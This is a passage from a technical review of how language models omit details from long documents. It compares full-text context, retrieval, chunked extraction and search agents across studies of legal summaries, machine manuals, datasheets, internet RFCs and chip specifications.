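To test whether the models could recover the missing details, Dou and colleagues replaced the summary with a procedure that splits all the case documents into 16,000-token chunks and processes them in chronological order. At each step, the model receives one chunk and the details found so far for a checklist item, and it can keep those details or add new ones.

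Recall was on average 28.2 percentage points higher than in the summaries by the five best commercial models, although the procedure ran on smaller open-weight models. It rose for all nine groups of items, with gains ranging from 13.9 points for basic case information to 36.6 for settlements and 45.9 for related cases. The two methods differed in several ways at once, since the model in the procedure also dealt with one item at a time and did not have to write a readable summary.

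The procedure resembles incremental updating, but the model adds to a list instead of compressing a text, so early details are less likely to disappear. Dou and colleagues report that wrong details also persisted from chunk to chunk and lowered precision. However, they compared the list with an expert's summary, so some of the details counted as wrong may have been true ones that the expert left out as unimportant. An engineer who wants every requirement would want the list to include those details.

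The researchers also built an agent that can fill in the checklist without reading everything. It has six tools:

- one lists the documents with their types and lengths
- one reads up to 10,000 tokens of a document
- one searches for a text pattern and returns the matches with some surrounding text
- three look up, add to and correct the checklist.

Each entry must include a quotation and its location in the source, so a person can check it. The agent starts each step with a fresh prompt to keep its context short. This prompt contains the task, the details found so far and a record of which parts of the documents the agent has explored. It also includes the full results of the agent's last five actions, but only a brief note, such as "read 3,000 tokens", on each of up to 95 earlier ones.

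The best version used 26 agents, one for each item. With Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, it had an F1 of 43.5, compared with 38.8 for the best chunk-by-chunk run. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 with the whole case in context and a separate prompt for each item. The agents used 36 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and 59 per cent fewer than the chunk-by-chunk procedure with the same Qwen model. They saved tokens by skipping text, and their recall was lower than that of the other methods. This may be acceptable for a quick account of a case, but the chunk-by-chunk procedure is better for listing all the requirements in a specification.

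The model also affected how much the agents read. GPT-oss 20B used the search tool for 69 to 79 per cent of its actions, while Qwen3 mostly opened and read documents. A single agent responsible for all 26 items did poorly with either model.

### From the main point to the details

Summaries lose details much faster than main points. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. They divided 16 recent novels, averaging 101,000 tokens each, into 4,000-token chunks, and GPT-4o built a hierarchy of facts for each chunk, with the central theme at the root, supporting ideas on the branches and specific details on the leaves. In a specification, the root might be that a pump controller has safety functions, a branch that it must enter a safe state after a fault, and a leaf the time limit for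 entering that state.

The researchers then gave six models a whole novel and a question about one chunk of it, and asked for a summary that answered the question. Half of the 814 questions were about meaning and half were about events. The table shows the range of recall across the models.

| Level of fact | Questions about meaning | Questions about events |
|---|---|---|
| Root (central theme) | 76–90% | 77–95% |
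| Branch (supporting idea) | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Leaf (specific detail) | 11–27% | 15–38% |

Some of this decline is appropriate, because a good answer to a broad question need not include every detail. The correlation between an answer's length and its recall was close to zero, which counts against the idea that a longer summary would be enough to recover the details.

Recall was also lower for chunks from the middle of the book, between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through, with the largest drop, up to 10 percentage points, for details. The models tested were larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Chroma's needle tests found no such weakness in models a year newer, but those tests only required finding a single sentence. A model that can do that may still draw unevenly on different parts of a document when summarising it.

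In a smaller comparison, a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 trained to reason had recall 6.9 points lower than the ordinary version, but its statements were more often accurate. A reviewer who checked only accuracy would have preferred the model that left out more.

### How people compare

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human summaries of Chinese novels, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union laws. Paid readers, who did not know who had written each summary, ranked the human one above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. The human summaries did better on informativeness and accuracy, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude were more coherent.

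The advantage of human summaries grew with the length of the source. The researchers divided 4,188 scientific papers into three equal groups by length and had the five models rate the summaries from 1 to 5, excluding each model's ratings of its own work. Human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest.

These human summaries were news articles for the general public, and their writers often added background that was not in the paper, so part of their lead may come from better explanation rather than fewer omissions. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which may have made their summaries of some documents worse. But the limit is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources.

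Better prompts helped only a little. In a smaller test across all five kinds of text, readers found the human summary more informative than a model's 71 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when the models first had to list the most important claims and the evidence for them, and to 69 per cent when they checked a draft for omissions and revised it.

The published human summaries could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also paid people to write 120 new ones. For every kind of text, the human lead in informativeness was larger with the new summaries than with the published ones. It was largest for European Union laws (0.51 points), although that figure is based on only 24 documents. Of the five kinds of text, laws are the most similar to specifications, because they also consist of definitions, cross-references and binding provisions.

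### How far the results apply to specifications

None of these studies measured how many requirements a model keeps when it summarises a specification, so their percentages may not apply directly to specifications. Deng and colleagues name technical documentation as a subject for future tests. The models in the legal and literary studies are also at least a year old, and newer ones may be better at choosing what to keep.

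In one respect, the legal study probably understates how much a summary of a specification would leave out. The models missed almost half of what experts had chosen as worth reporting, but a specification review needs all the requirements, including those that no expert would put in a summary. A model should find it easier to list requirements than to pick out the important rulings in a lawsuit, because requirements are usually numbered and contain words such as "must". However, this does not create more room in a short summary.

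Models also omit material from other professional documents. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent evaluations found omission to be the most common failure in summaries of medical records. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), models converted food-safety regulations into structured descriptions of what software must do. Although this task called for a faithful conversion rather than a summary, reviewers found that the results sometimes lacked details, clauses or entire requirements.

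## Which misses less: full text, retrieved passages or a condensed version?

A fair comparison gives one model the same task on the same documents and changes only whether it reads the full text, retrieved passages or a condensed version. Recall in a study of legal summaries cannot be compared directly with recall in a telecom search system, because the documents, questions and models all differ. Several studies from 2026 come close to a fair comparison, though most of them also changed something else. In these studies, the best option depended largely on whether the task needed one fact, a set of known details or everything in the document.

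### Questions with a short answer

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 162 safety questions about a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. Each model answered every question twice, once with all the manuals in context and once with passages from a search. The manuals came to about 248,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the example specification, and the passages to about 8,400. Another model compared the answers with reference answers that experts had validated.

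Models answered correctly 73.1 per cent of the time when given the full text, 65.4 per cent when given passages found by a search by meaning, and about 61 per cent when given passages found by a keyword search. Full text and search by meaning often failed on different questions. In 324 pairs of answers, only the answer from the full text was right in 52 pairs, and only the answer from retrieved passages was right in 27. Both were wrong in about 60 pairs, sometimes because the manuals' text did not contain the answer and the judge marked a model wrong for saying so.

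Retrieval has more trouble when an answer needs several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the answers to questions that each required two to four facts. The first ten chunks retrieved contained at least one of the required facts for 82 per cent of the questions, but all the required facts for only 19 per cent.

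The comparison on news articles is biased towards full text, because the model that read the articles directly received a smaller set that always included the right ones. In a fairer test, full text and retrieval both used the same 11 research papers for each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, full text scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the better of two retrieval methods with each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, the test had only 38 answerable questions, and retrieval supplied only three paragraphs. Part of the gap came from refusals, which a user would at least notice. The models declined 24 to 40 per cent of the answerable questions with retrieved text and 13 to 18 per cent with full text.

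A search can return more text, but then it loses much of its advantage. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, the model had to connect the question to a hidden sentence through general knowledge, such as the fact that a vegan cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. In a text of a million characters, the search had to return more than 202,000 to be sure of including the evidence.

*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) reports a wider gap on questions about film scripts, with 52.9 per cent answered correctly from the full script and 35.4 per cent from ordinary retrieval. The paper's own method, which prepares an index in advance, did better than the full script. It used 3.3 million tokens for 295 questions, including those needed to build the index, compared with 12.0 million for full text. A condensed version can produce more correct answers than full text when its design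 suits the questions.

### Details that a search does not look for

An engineer often wants many details from one document, and some are easier to miss than others. In *RegExtract*, Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) had models fill in forms about 20 US state documents that regulate PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals. Two experts had annotated 488 fields, each with the passage that supports it. Some fields record facts about the document, such as its date, reference number and legal status. Others record details of one of the 46 regulations in the collection, such as the products it covers and any exceptions.

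The researchers condensed the documents in two ways. In one, they kept the 512-token chunks that a language model classified as relevant. In the other, they kept the ten 256-token chunks that a search matched most closely to a prompt about PFAS regulations. Both versions retained nearly as much of the experts' evidence as the full text, with overall scores 0.03 to 0.06 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses were larger for evidence about references, dates and status, perhaps because it often appears away from the passages about chemicals.

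Six models extracted information from the full text, but only GPT-4o worked with all three versions.

| GPT-4o's scores | Full text | Chunks chosen by a model | Chunks found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field values for regulations (average) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Finding the regulations (F1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Document reference | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Document date | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
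| Document status | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Definition of PFAS | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Documents with usable output | 17 | 19 | 19 |

Full text had the best field values, but its lead depends on how malformed outputs are counted. GPT-4o returned malformed output for three of the full documents and for one document in each condensed set, and the averages exclude these. Counting them as zero would lower the full-text score to 0.63 and both condensed scores to about 0.67. That would penalize full text too heavily, though, because another prompt gave usable output for all 20 full documents and scored 0.73, compared with 0.70 for both condensed versions.

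Retrieval's lead in finding the regulations also depends on the prompt. The researchers tried five prompts on both versions. Retrieval did better with only one, full text did better with three, and the two tied with the other.

The losses in references and dates are larger. GPT-4o got 9 of 17 references right from the full text and 5 of 19 from the retrieved chunks. For dates, it got 12 of 17 and 9 of 19. It scored higher on the status field with retrieved chunks, even though they had lost some of the evidence. The model picks the status from a short list, so it can sometimes guess correctly, and one or two documents can change the score noticeably in such a small set.

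All 20 documents fitted in the models' context windows, which made the full-text comparison possible. Ten of the larger chunks often covered the whole document. Retrieval could miss more in the example specification, where ten chunks of 256 tokens are about 1 per cent of the text. GPT-4o missed some regulations even with the full text. Its average recall for them was between 0.83 and 0.88 with all three versions, although a document contained only 2.3 regulations on average.

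Revision numbers, units and general rules near the front of a specification are the equivalents of the missing dates and references. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks where a model must follow instructions scattered through a document. Retrieval tended to find the text that answered the question but miss the rules about what a valid answer had to include, exclude or check. Retrieval did not reliably improve on full text.

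Missing details may not make the final text look worse. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) had Claude models describe the functions of human genes from paper abstracts, then repeated the work with full papers for a test set. Across 76 genes, full papers yielded 1,075 findings instead of 925, but the reading step used about 15 times as many tokens. Even so, a judging model rated the full-paper descriptions better in only 20 cases and the abstract-based ones better in 24, with 33 ties. The researchers could obtain only about 46 per cent of the papers in full, so complete access might have yielded more findings. Abstracts seem sufficient for an overview of a gene, but an inventory of findings for these genes based on abstracts alone would lack at least 150.

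### How much of a gap comes from the prompts?

Clinical-trial protocols resemble specifications because they are long, set out what staff must do and spread related details across sections. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, compared two ways of extracting information from 23 protocols. Their retrieval system, which respects section boundaries, scored 87.8 per cent, while a model with the whole protocol in context scored 62.6 per cent. The researchers work for Banting Health AI and were testing their own system.

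The two systems differed in much more than how the text reached the model. The retrieval system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with a separate prompt for each detail or small group of details. The other system used the older GPT-4o, with one long prompt for each of six categories. For the schedule of events, software located the pages with the schedule table and a model read them as images, without any text retrieval.

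| Category | Retrieval, newer Claude models | Retrieval, GPT-4o generation | Whole protocol, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 92.3% | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| General information | 83.5% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| Criteria for joining the trial | 84.7% | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Treatments | 92.8% | 68.6% | 53.1% |
| Site requirements | 81.2% | 46.2% | 38.6% |
| Schedule of events | 92.7% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
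| Average | 87.8% | 69.6% | 62.6% |

The middle column, a fairer comparison, shows an earlier version of the retrieval system that used GPT-4o for the schedule and the smaller GPT-4o mini for everything else. Of the 25.2 points between the two headline scores, 18.2 came from newer models and later improvements to the retrieval system. The earlier system scored only 7.0 points higher than using the whole protocol, or about 5 points higher if the schedule is excluded.

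Those remaining points reflect both retrieval and narrower prompts. The study cannot separate the two because it did not test the whole protocol with narrow prompts. Their combined effect may be larger than 5 points, since the retrieval system led despite using a smaller model.

Giving the model the whole protocol worked best for the criteria for joining a trial, even compared with the newer retrieval system. These criteria form long lists, and the researchers suspect that the embedding model's 512-token limit was too small for them. The earlier retrieval system had its largest lead on adverse events, where the information is spread across several sections. Using a separate query for each detail helps with scattered evidence, which is usually hard for retrieval, because no single search has to find it all. When asked for one protocol's definition of an adverse event, GPT-4o gave a passage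 about bleeding events instead.

Babaeipour and colleagues also report that AI assistance saved at least 40 per cent of staff time, but this figure does not compare full text with retrieval. Thirteen trial coordinators filled in one form from scratch and corrected another that the earlier retrieval system had filled in. The median time fell by 40 per cent, from 150 to 90 minutes, and the average fell by 28 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues did time both methods on the machine manuals. Full text took 4.7 seconds on average and search by meaning took 5.4, but the difference was not significant.

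### Reading only what the question needs

An agent can search a document and open parts of it as needed, so nobody has to decide in advance how many passages to give it. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia compared this approach with giving the model the full text on seven benchmarks. Their agent searched the files for words or patterns and read at most 8,000 characters at a time. If its context filled up, it summarised its progress and continued in a new conversation.

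Selective reading changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the benchmark and settings. The researchers conclude that tasks with long inputs do not need long contexts. The table shows the results with contexts limited to 16,000 tokens, or 48,000 for the needle test.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
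|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (several reports, legal cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (mostly retrieval) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (perfect answers) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
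| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The largest gains are weak evidence against long contexts because the models often cannot have received the full input, so these results seem to compare selective reading with truncation. RULER's inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, but Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000. BABILong had 550 questions with inputs of five lengths, up to a million tokens. If the questions were evenly divided among the lengths, the 110 longest inputs would contain 110 million tokens, yet each model took in only about 70 million for the entire benchmark.

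GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.5 on RULER with full input, even though its context window was large enough. This is hard to reconcile with the 91.5 that OpenAI reports for it at similar lengths on MRCR, another retrieval test.

The LongBench v2 result has the opposite problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have read selectively in both runs. The benchmark's documents contain between 8,000 and about 2 million words, but the model took in only about 18,000 new tokens per question in the supposed full-input run.

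Some of the agents' improvement on LOONG may come from extra reasoning, because they generated over 3,000 tokens per question, including search commands, while the models with full input generated fewer than 200. On AA-LCR, where inputs averaged about 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only one more question in 100 correctly.

Counting-Stars gives a cleaner comparison. Its texts are no longer than 128,000 tokens, and the model must report all 32 marked numbers scattered through each one. Selective reading produced perfect answers more often with both models, so it can produce a complete list when every item has a recognisable marker. In a specification, a search for "must" and "shall" could find most requirements, though it would miss those written in a table without either word.

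### Why a full review is different

Belcak and colleagues also compared the length of Opus 4.5's conversations, including everything it read, with document length on LongBench v2 and LOONG. For most questions, conversation length stayed in roughly the same range even when the documents were many times longer. The researchers infer that the questions required little of the input. Their instructions to read only what was needed and not to try to output the whole document probably also contributed.

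To review every module, an agent must read the whole specification. The example specification has 240,000 tokens, which takes about 120 reads of the maximum size, and a specification twice as long takes twice as many. An agent that always read 24,000 tokens would cover 10 per cent of the example and 5 per cent of the longer document. High accuracy on questions that need only a few passages does not show that an agent would read enough for a full review.

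The study does support the narrower claim that a model does not need the entire document in context at once. An agent could review one module, save its findings and continue with the next in a fresh context. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out tasks that benefit from long contexts or proved that short contexts are always enough.

They also concede that a summary of fixed size must eventually lose details, such as the results of a long series of coin tosses. They solve this by storing the full record outside the context and letting the agent look things up in it. In a specification review, the agent could likewise keep a table with a row for each requirement.

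### What a long context costs

A model keeps the keys and values of its whole context in memory while it writes, so longer contexts take more computation and leave less memory for other users' requests. Belcak and colleagues measured how much the cost per generated token rose between windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. The rise was smallest for GLM 5.2, at 3.6 times, and largest for Qwen 3 Coder Next, at 7 times. These figures exclude processing the document before the model starts to write.

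The paper estimates that selective reading and short contexts could make some tasks up to 233 times cheaper, but this assumes providers lower their prices for short contexts. At the prices customers paid, the largest saving was 70-fold, on the needle test. On LongBench v2, GPT-5.6 Sol's short contexts cost 14 per cent more, although the paper estimates they could be 4.4 times cheaper.

For the machine manuals, full text cost about 12 cents per question and retrieval about half a cent. At those prices, using full text for 1,000 questions would cost $118 instead of $4.50 and produce 77 more correct answers, so each extra correct answer would cost about $1.50. That may be worth paying for questions about an emergency stop.

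Providers can also charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed for the same customer. For both models in the Nvidia study, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. A similar discount on the manuals would reduce the ratio from 26 to about 3.

### Which tasks suit which route

Retrieval works well for questions that depend on a few passages and use wording similar to those passages, especially when the documents are too long for the context window or people ask many questions about them. An agent works better when each passage determines what to look up next, as with the pump requirement and its table. An agent can also list every item if they all share a searchable marker.

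Full text works better when a question connects several modules, when chunking would split a long list, or when a general rule applies but nobody would think to search for it. Condensing works best for a single, well-defined topic in a document that covers many others. To avoid the kind of loss found in the PFAS documents, an engineer can add the title page, revision history and definitions to the selected chunks.

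For a review of every requirement, full text gives the model all of them, but the Oolong results show that it may still miss many when it has to process them together. Smaller tasks may help, as they did when Dou and colleagues had a model fill in a checklist chunk by chunk. An engineer could keep the whole specification in context and ask about one module at a time. For the example specification, this takes 40 calls and costs $96 in uncached GPT-6 Astra input, compared with $2.40 for a single pass. Sending each module with only the shared definitions would be much cheaper, but the model would miss contradictions between modules.

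## What has been found on real engineering specifications?

Several research groups have built systems that split engineering documents into parts and then reconnect the parts that belong together. They tested these systems on component datasheets, security standards and the documents that define internet protocols.

To measure what a system misses, someone first has to list everything it should find, which can take hours for a single document. People worked out the right answers by hand from real documents in only two of the studies, one on datasheets and one on internet protocols. The other studies mostly counted software bugs or working designs. Such counts can show that a system is useful, but a system that finds dozens of bugs may still overlook half the rules in a document.

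### Checking that components fit together

Before engineers build a circuit board, they must check that its components can work together. For example, a sensor's signal must have a voltage high enough for the processor to detect, but not high enough to damage it. Manufacturers give these limits in datasheets, which often list several similar values for different operating conditions and versions of a part.

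In *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification*, Qiao and Dick (2026) gave GPT-5.4 five datasheets totalling about 223,000 tokens, slightly less than the example specification. The model left out several properties that the checks required, even though the prompt described them. A property here is one characteristic of a part, such as its supply voltage, with the conditions under which it applies. Qiao and Dick report that omissions became more frequent as they added datasheets, but not by how much.

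Their own system, DEVICES, never gives the model all the datasheets at once. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts properties from each datasheet in chunks and arranges them in a property graph. This is a tree that groups, for instance, everything about one type of data connection.
2. The engineer describes in plain English how the parts connect. From this, the model builds a second graph showing which parts share a power supply, a data connection or an environment.
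3. For each shared connection, the software selects criteria that the researchers wrote in advance. A criterion lists the properties needed, the comparison to make and what to do if a value is missing.
4. The model searches the property graph for the required properties, looking at no more than 20 candidates at a time. It returns only their reference numbers, and the software fetches the stored values, so the model cannot miscopy them.
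5. The model writes a short Python program that does the arithmetic and makes the comparisons.

For SPI, a common type of connection between chips, the criterion for the voltage that represents a 1 has two parts:

lowest voltage the sender may output ≥ lowest voltage the receiver recognises

highest voltage the sender may output ≤ highest voltage the receiver accepts

In step 5, the software places each property next to the instruction that uses it, repeating the property where necessary. The model overlooked properties more often when the researchers listed them all once in a shared block.

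Power is harder to check in pieces, because a supply has to cover everything connected downstream. If a part uses P₀ itself and supplies parts that need P₁, P₂ and so on, it draws

P = P₀ + P₁/η₁ + P₂/η₂ + …

where each η is the efficiency of the power transfer. A regulator that uses 0.1 watts and supplies parts needing 0.3 and 0.5 watts at 80 per cent efficiency therefore draws 1.1 watts. DEVICES starts at the far ends of the power network and passes only the total to the next check, so the model never needs the whole network in its context. A specification review could similarly carry a few shared values from module to module, provided someone knows in advance which values matter.

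The researchers tested DEVICES on seven designs, using 34 datasheets with 1,210 pages. They worked out by hand which properties each check needed, how to carry it out and what it should conclude. A check counted as correct only if the system got all three right.

| Method | Correct checks |
|---|---|
| All datasheets with a simple request | 14.9% |
| All datasheets with the written criteria | 62.7% |
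| DEVICES | 97.5% |

The criteria brought the largest gain. Without them, the model often skipped required checks, and the ones it skipped varied from run to run. But 14.9 per cent is a harsh score, because the model was not told which checks the researchers wanted. The gap between 62.7 and 97.5 per cent is better evidence that splitting the work helps, since both methods used the same criteria.

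Omissions account for only part of that gap. With all the datasheets in its context, the model sometimes combined the current limit of one kind of pin with the voltage limits of another. The strict scoring also marks a check as wrong if the model reaches the right conclusion from the wrong value.

Qiao and Dick report that DEVICES needs 8.6 times fewer input tokens than prompting with the full datasheets. However, they count only the tokens used in the last step, to write the programs, and not those used to build and search the property graph. For a single design, the whole process could use more tokens than one long prompt. It is more likely to use fewer when engineers reuse the graph for many designs.

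OpenAI's newer models find passages in long contexts much more reliably than GPT-5.4, so they may omit fewer properties. Qiao and Dick expect engineers to respond to better models by analysing larger systems. Better reading of text would not help with figures, which DEVICES does not process. DEVICES cannot check switching regulators, a common type of power supply, because their datasheets usually give efficiency as curves on a graph.

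### Listing every property in a datasheet

DEVICES can use only the properties in its graph. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026), a companion study of 20 datasheets with 1,040 pages, compared two ways of building this graph. GPT-5.4 either received a whole datasheet and produced the graph in one response, or extracted properties from one chunk at a time. The software kept each table whole so that values stayed with their column headings.

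The single responses yielded about 2,100 properties that the cited text supported, or roughly 105 per datasheet. Working in chunks yielded about 17,200, or 860 per datasheet. Nobody had a complete list of the properties, so the researchers measured how much of each graph the other covered.

| | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response properties, in the chunk-based graph | 83.6% | 16.2% | 0.2% |
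| Chunk-based properties, in the single-response graph | 10.5% | 28.9% | 60.6% |

The limit on output length may explain much of this difference. A single response had to contain the whole graph, with an exact quotation from the datasheet for every property. At 100 tokens each, 860 properties would take 86,000 tokens. The model may therefore have used far more of the datasheet than it wrote down.

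The chunk-based graph was also more accurate, with 98.8 per cent of its properties supported by the cited text, compared with 76.1 per cent for the single response. But this comparison favours chunks, because the software automatically cited the whole chunk as evidence, while the single response had to quote the text and any deviation from the exact wording counted as an error.

Even the much larger graph lacked some detail for about one in six of the properties in the smaller one. The true share of missing properties could be higher, because both methods may have overlooked the same ones.

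Analysing a specification in chunks also produces duplicate properties, and merging them can delete one that only looked like a duplicate. For one motion sensor, three rounds of merging reduced 1,027 properties to 738. The researchers inspected 50 merges and found them all valid.

### Measuring recall on internet standards

Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents that define internet protocols, are structured much like other technical specifications. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents ParCleanse, which extracts the format of a protocol's messages from its RFC and uses it to test software that reads them.

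Their study provides the clearest evidence of what a model misses, because two of the researchers first wrote out the complete formats of nine protocols by hand, which took half an hour to six hours per protocol. The formats include 42 message types, 365 fields (the separate pieces of data in a message) and 214 constraints on what the fields may contain.

ParCleanse splits an RFC at its headings and has GPT-4o summarise each section. The model then uses the summaries to identify which sections give the details of others. For example, the RFC for the routing protocol Babel describes the whole packet in section 4.1, the general form of the items inside it in 4.2 and the particular kinds of item in 4.4. The table of contents puts these sections on the same level, but ParCleanse arranges them in a tree, with 4.2 under 4.1 and 4.4 under 4.2.

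The model then writes a formal description of the message format in each section, and a program checks the syntax. Finally, the model merges the descriptions from the bottom of the tree up. Unlike the hierarchical summaries of books, these descriptions come from the full text of each section. Here, the summaries mainly show how the sections fit together.

Finally, ParCleanse corrects the extracted rules by sending test messages to existing software. If the software's behaviour conflicts with a rule, the model rereads the relevant section to decide which is wrong. The table shows recall without splitting, with splitting and with the correction added.

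| What the model had to find | Number | Whole RFC in one prompt | Section by section | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message types | 42 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Field names | 365 | 54% | 94% | 95% |
| Field types | 365 | 37% | 89% | 91% |
| Constraints on one field | 189 | 26% | 68% | 82% |
| Constraints linking several fields | 25 | 0% | 44% | 44% |

The RFCs averaged only 62 pages, and the researchers removed unnecessary lines so that each fitted in the context window. Even so, GPT-4o missed almost half the field names when it received a whole RFC. As with the datasheets, it may have missed some of them because it had to write everything in one response. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. However, these RFCs, like the telecom standards, were probably in GPT-4o's training data, which may have raised its scores.

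Recall stayed lowest for constraints that link several fields. The complete system missed 14 of these 25 constraints, including all four in TCP. For example, TCP's header must end on a 32-bit boundary, but the RFC does not explain how to calculate the padding needed. The pump requirement in the example specification also depends on information elsewhere, but it gives the location of the time limit.

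The correction step worked well only because the model could reread the right section. When given only that section, it recognised all 11 cases in which an extracted rule was wrong, but it recognised none of them when given the whole RFC. The step also needs existing software to test against, which a team writing the specification for a new product may not have.

Zheng and colleagues used ParCleanse to find 69 bugs, 36 of which developers have confirmed. The system also missed more than half of the linking constraints, which readers could not have learned from the bug count alone.

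### Finding bugs without a complete list of rules

Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *CornerCase*, also extract rules from RFCs to test software, but they have no complete list of rules to compare theirs with. Their first prompts missed many rules, and the results improved when they gave GPT-5 one section at a time. The model copies each rule word for word and records its section number, so it cannot weaken a "MUST" by paraphrasing it. It then writes tests just inside and just outside the limit the rule sets.

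When a rule cites another section, the software adds that section's text to the prompt for writing tests, much as DeepSpecs does with telecom standards. It also gives the model only five rules at a time, because larger batches led to repetitive tests that covered the rules poorly.

CornerCase extracted 645 rules from five RFCs and wrote 2,026 tests. The researchers reported 42 problems to developers, who have acknowledged 26 as bugs. One mail server, for example, let a client start a second message before finishing the first, which the RFC forbids. But the system's recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many rules it should have extracted. The system is also designed to skip rules that its test set-up cannot check.

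To find out how much splitting helped, the researchers counted the tests on which different programs for the same protocol disagreed. For the web protocol HTTP, a single prompt with the whole RFC led to 13 disagreements, working section by section led to 131, and the complete system led to 297. For BGP, which routes traffic between networks, the corresponding numbers were 2, 45 and 64.

These increases probably overstate the gain in bugs found, since one bug can cause many disagreements. Across all five protocols, 1,059 disagreements led to only 42 reported problems. Still, the single prompts produced so few disagreements that they must have left much of the RFCs untested.

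*RFSeek and Ye Shall Find* (Rotman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes RFSeek, a tool that helps people understand a protocol by drawing a diagram of the states a connection can be in, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another. GPT-4.1 summarises the protocol's RFC section by section, with related passages from elsewhere added to each prompt, and then draws the diagram from the summaries. It also links every arrow to the original text that supports it.

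The researchers compared RFSeek's results with the diagrams printed in four RFCs. RFSeek missed six arrows for PPTP, two for QUIC and one each for DCCP and TCP. The researchers do not give the total number of arrows, so recall cannot be calculated from these figures.

The printed diagrams are incomplete too. RFSeek found a TCP state transition that the RFC describes in its text but omits from its diagram, and Linux implements it. A comparison with the printed diagram alone would have counted this correct transition as an error.

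The diagram lacked arrows for some of the changes of state in the summaries. The researchers told the model to extract every change of state that the summaries mentioned, but the total number of arrows did not increase. The model added some that the summaries stated explicitly and dropped others that it had previously inferred. It also dropped arrows it had found before when asked for a "precise and accurate" diagram. These trials were informal, but they suggest that asking for completeness may only change which items are missing.

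In another trial, the researchers removed the printed diagram from the TCP document. Some changes of state then disappeared from the summaries because only the diagram showed them. A system that skips figures could lose requirements in the same way.

RFSeek's links let a reader check any arrow in seconds. They do not help with a missing arrow, which has no link to follow.

### Turning a specification into a chip design

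*Spec2RTL-Agent* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a standard into hardware code. The system first summarises each section, then uses the summaries and the original document to divide the design into functions. For each function, one agent records the inputs, outputs and behaviour, with references to the original text, and another agent reviews the record. A detail missing from a summary can therefore still reach the design.

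The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on three US government security standards, including the widely used encryption standard AES.

| Version | Correct designs | Human interventions per design |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document, single attempt | 0 of 3 | not comparable |
| Without the stage that summarises and divides the document | 2 of 3 | 18.7 |
| Complete system | 3 of 3 | 4.3 |

The stage clearly helped, but three documents are a small sample. The comparison also removed the summaries, the division into functions and the records together, so it does not show how much each contributed. In particular, the researchers did not test a version that kept the summaries but withheld the original. They also did not measure how many of the standards' requirements the system captured.

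*ChatModel* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks explicitly for lost content. The system writes reference models, which are software versions of a chip that engineers use to test the hardware. One agent reads the specification in slices and writes a record for each module. A second agent checks the record against the original for missing logic. If it finds any, the first agent receives an error report and tries again. A third agent maps the connections between modules, and the system then writes and tests the code, starting with the smallest modules.

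With GPT-4o, ChatModel produced a working reference model within five attempts for 89.6 per cent of 300 designs. A simpler system, in which one agent analysed the specification and another wrote the code, did so for 46.4 per cent. On the 94 designs that the researchers collected to represent practical work, ChatModel's rate was 81.2 per cent and the simpler system's was 31.1 per cent.

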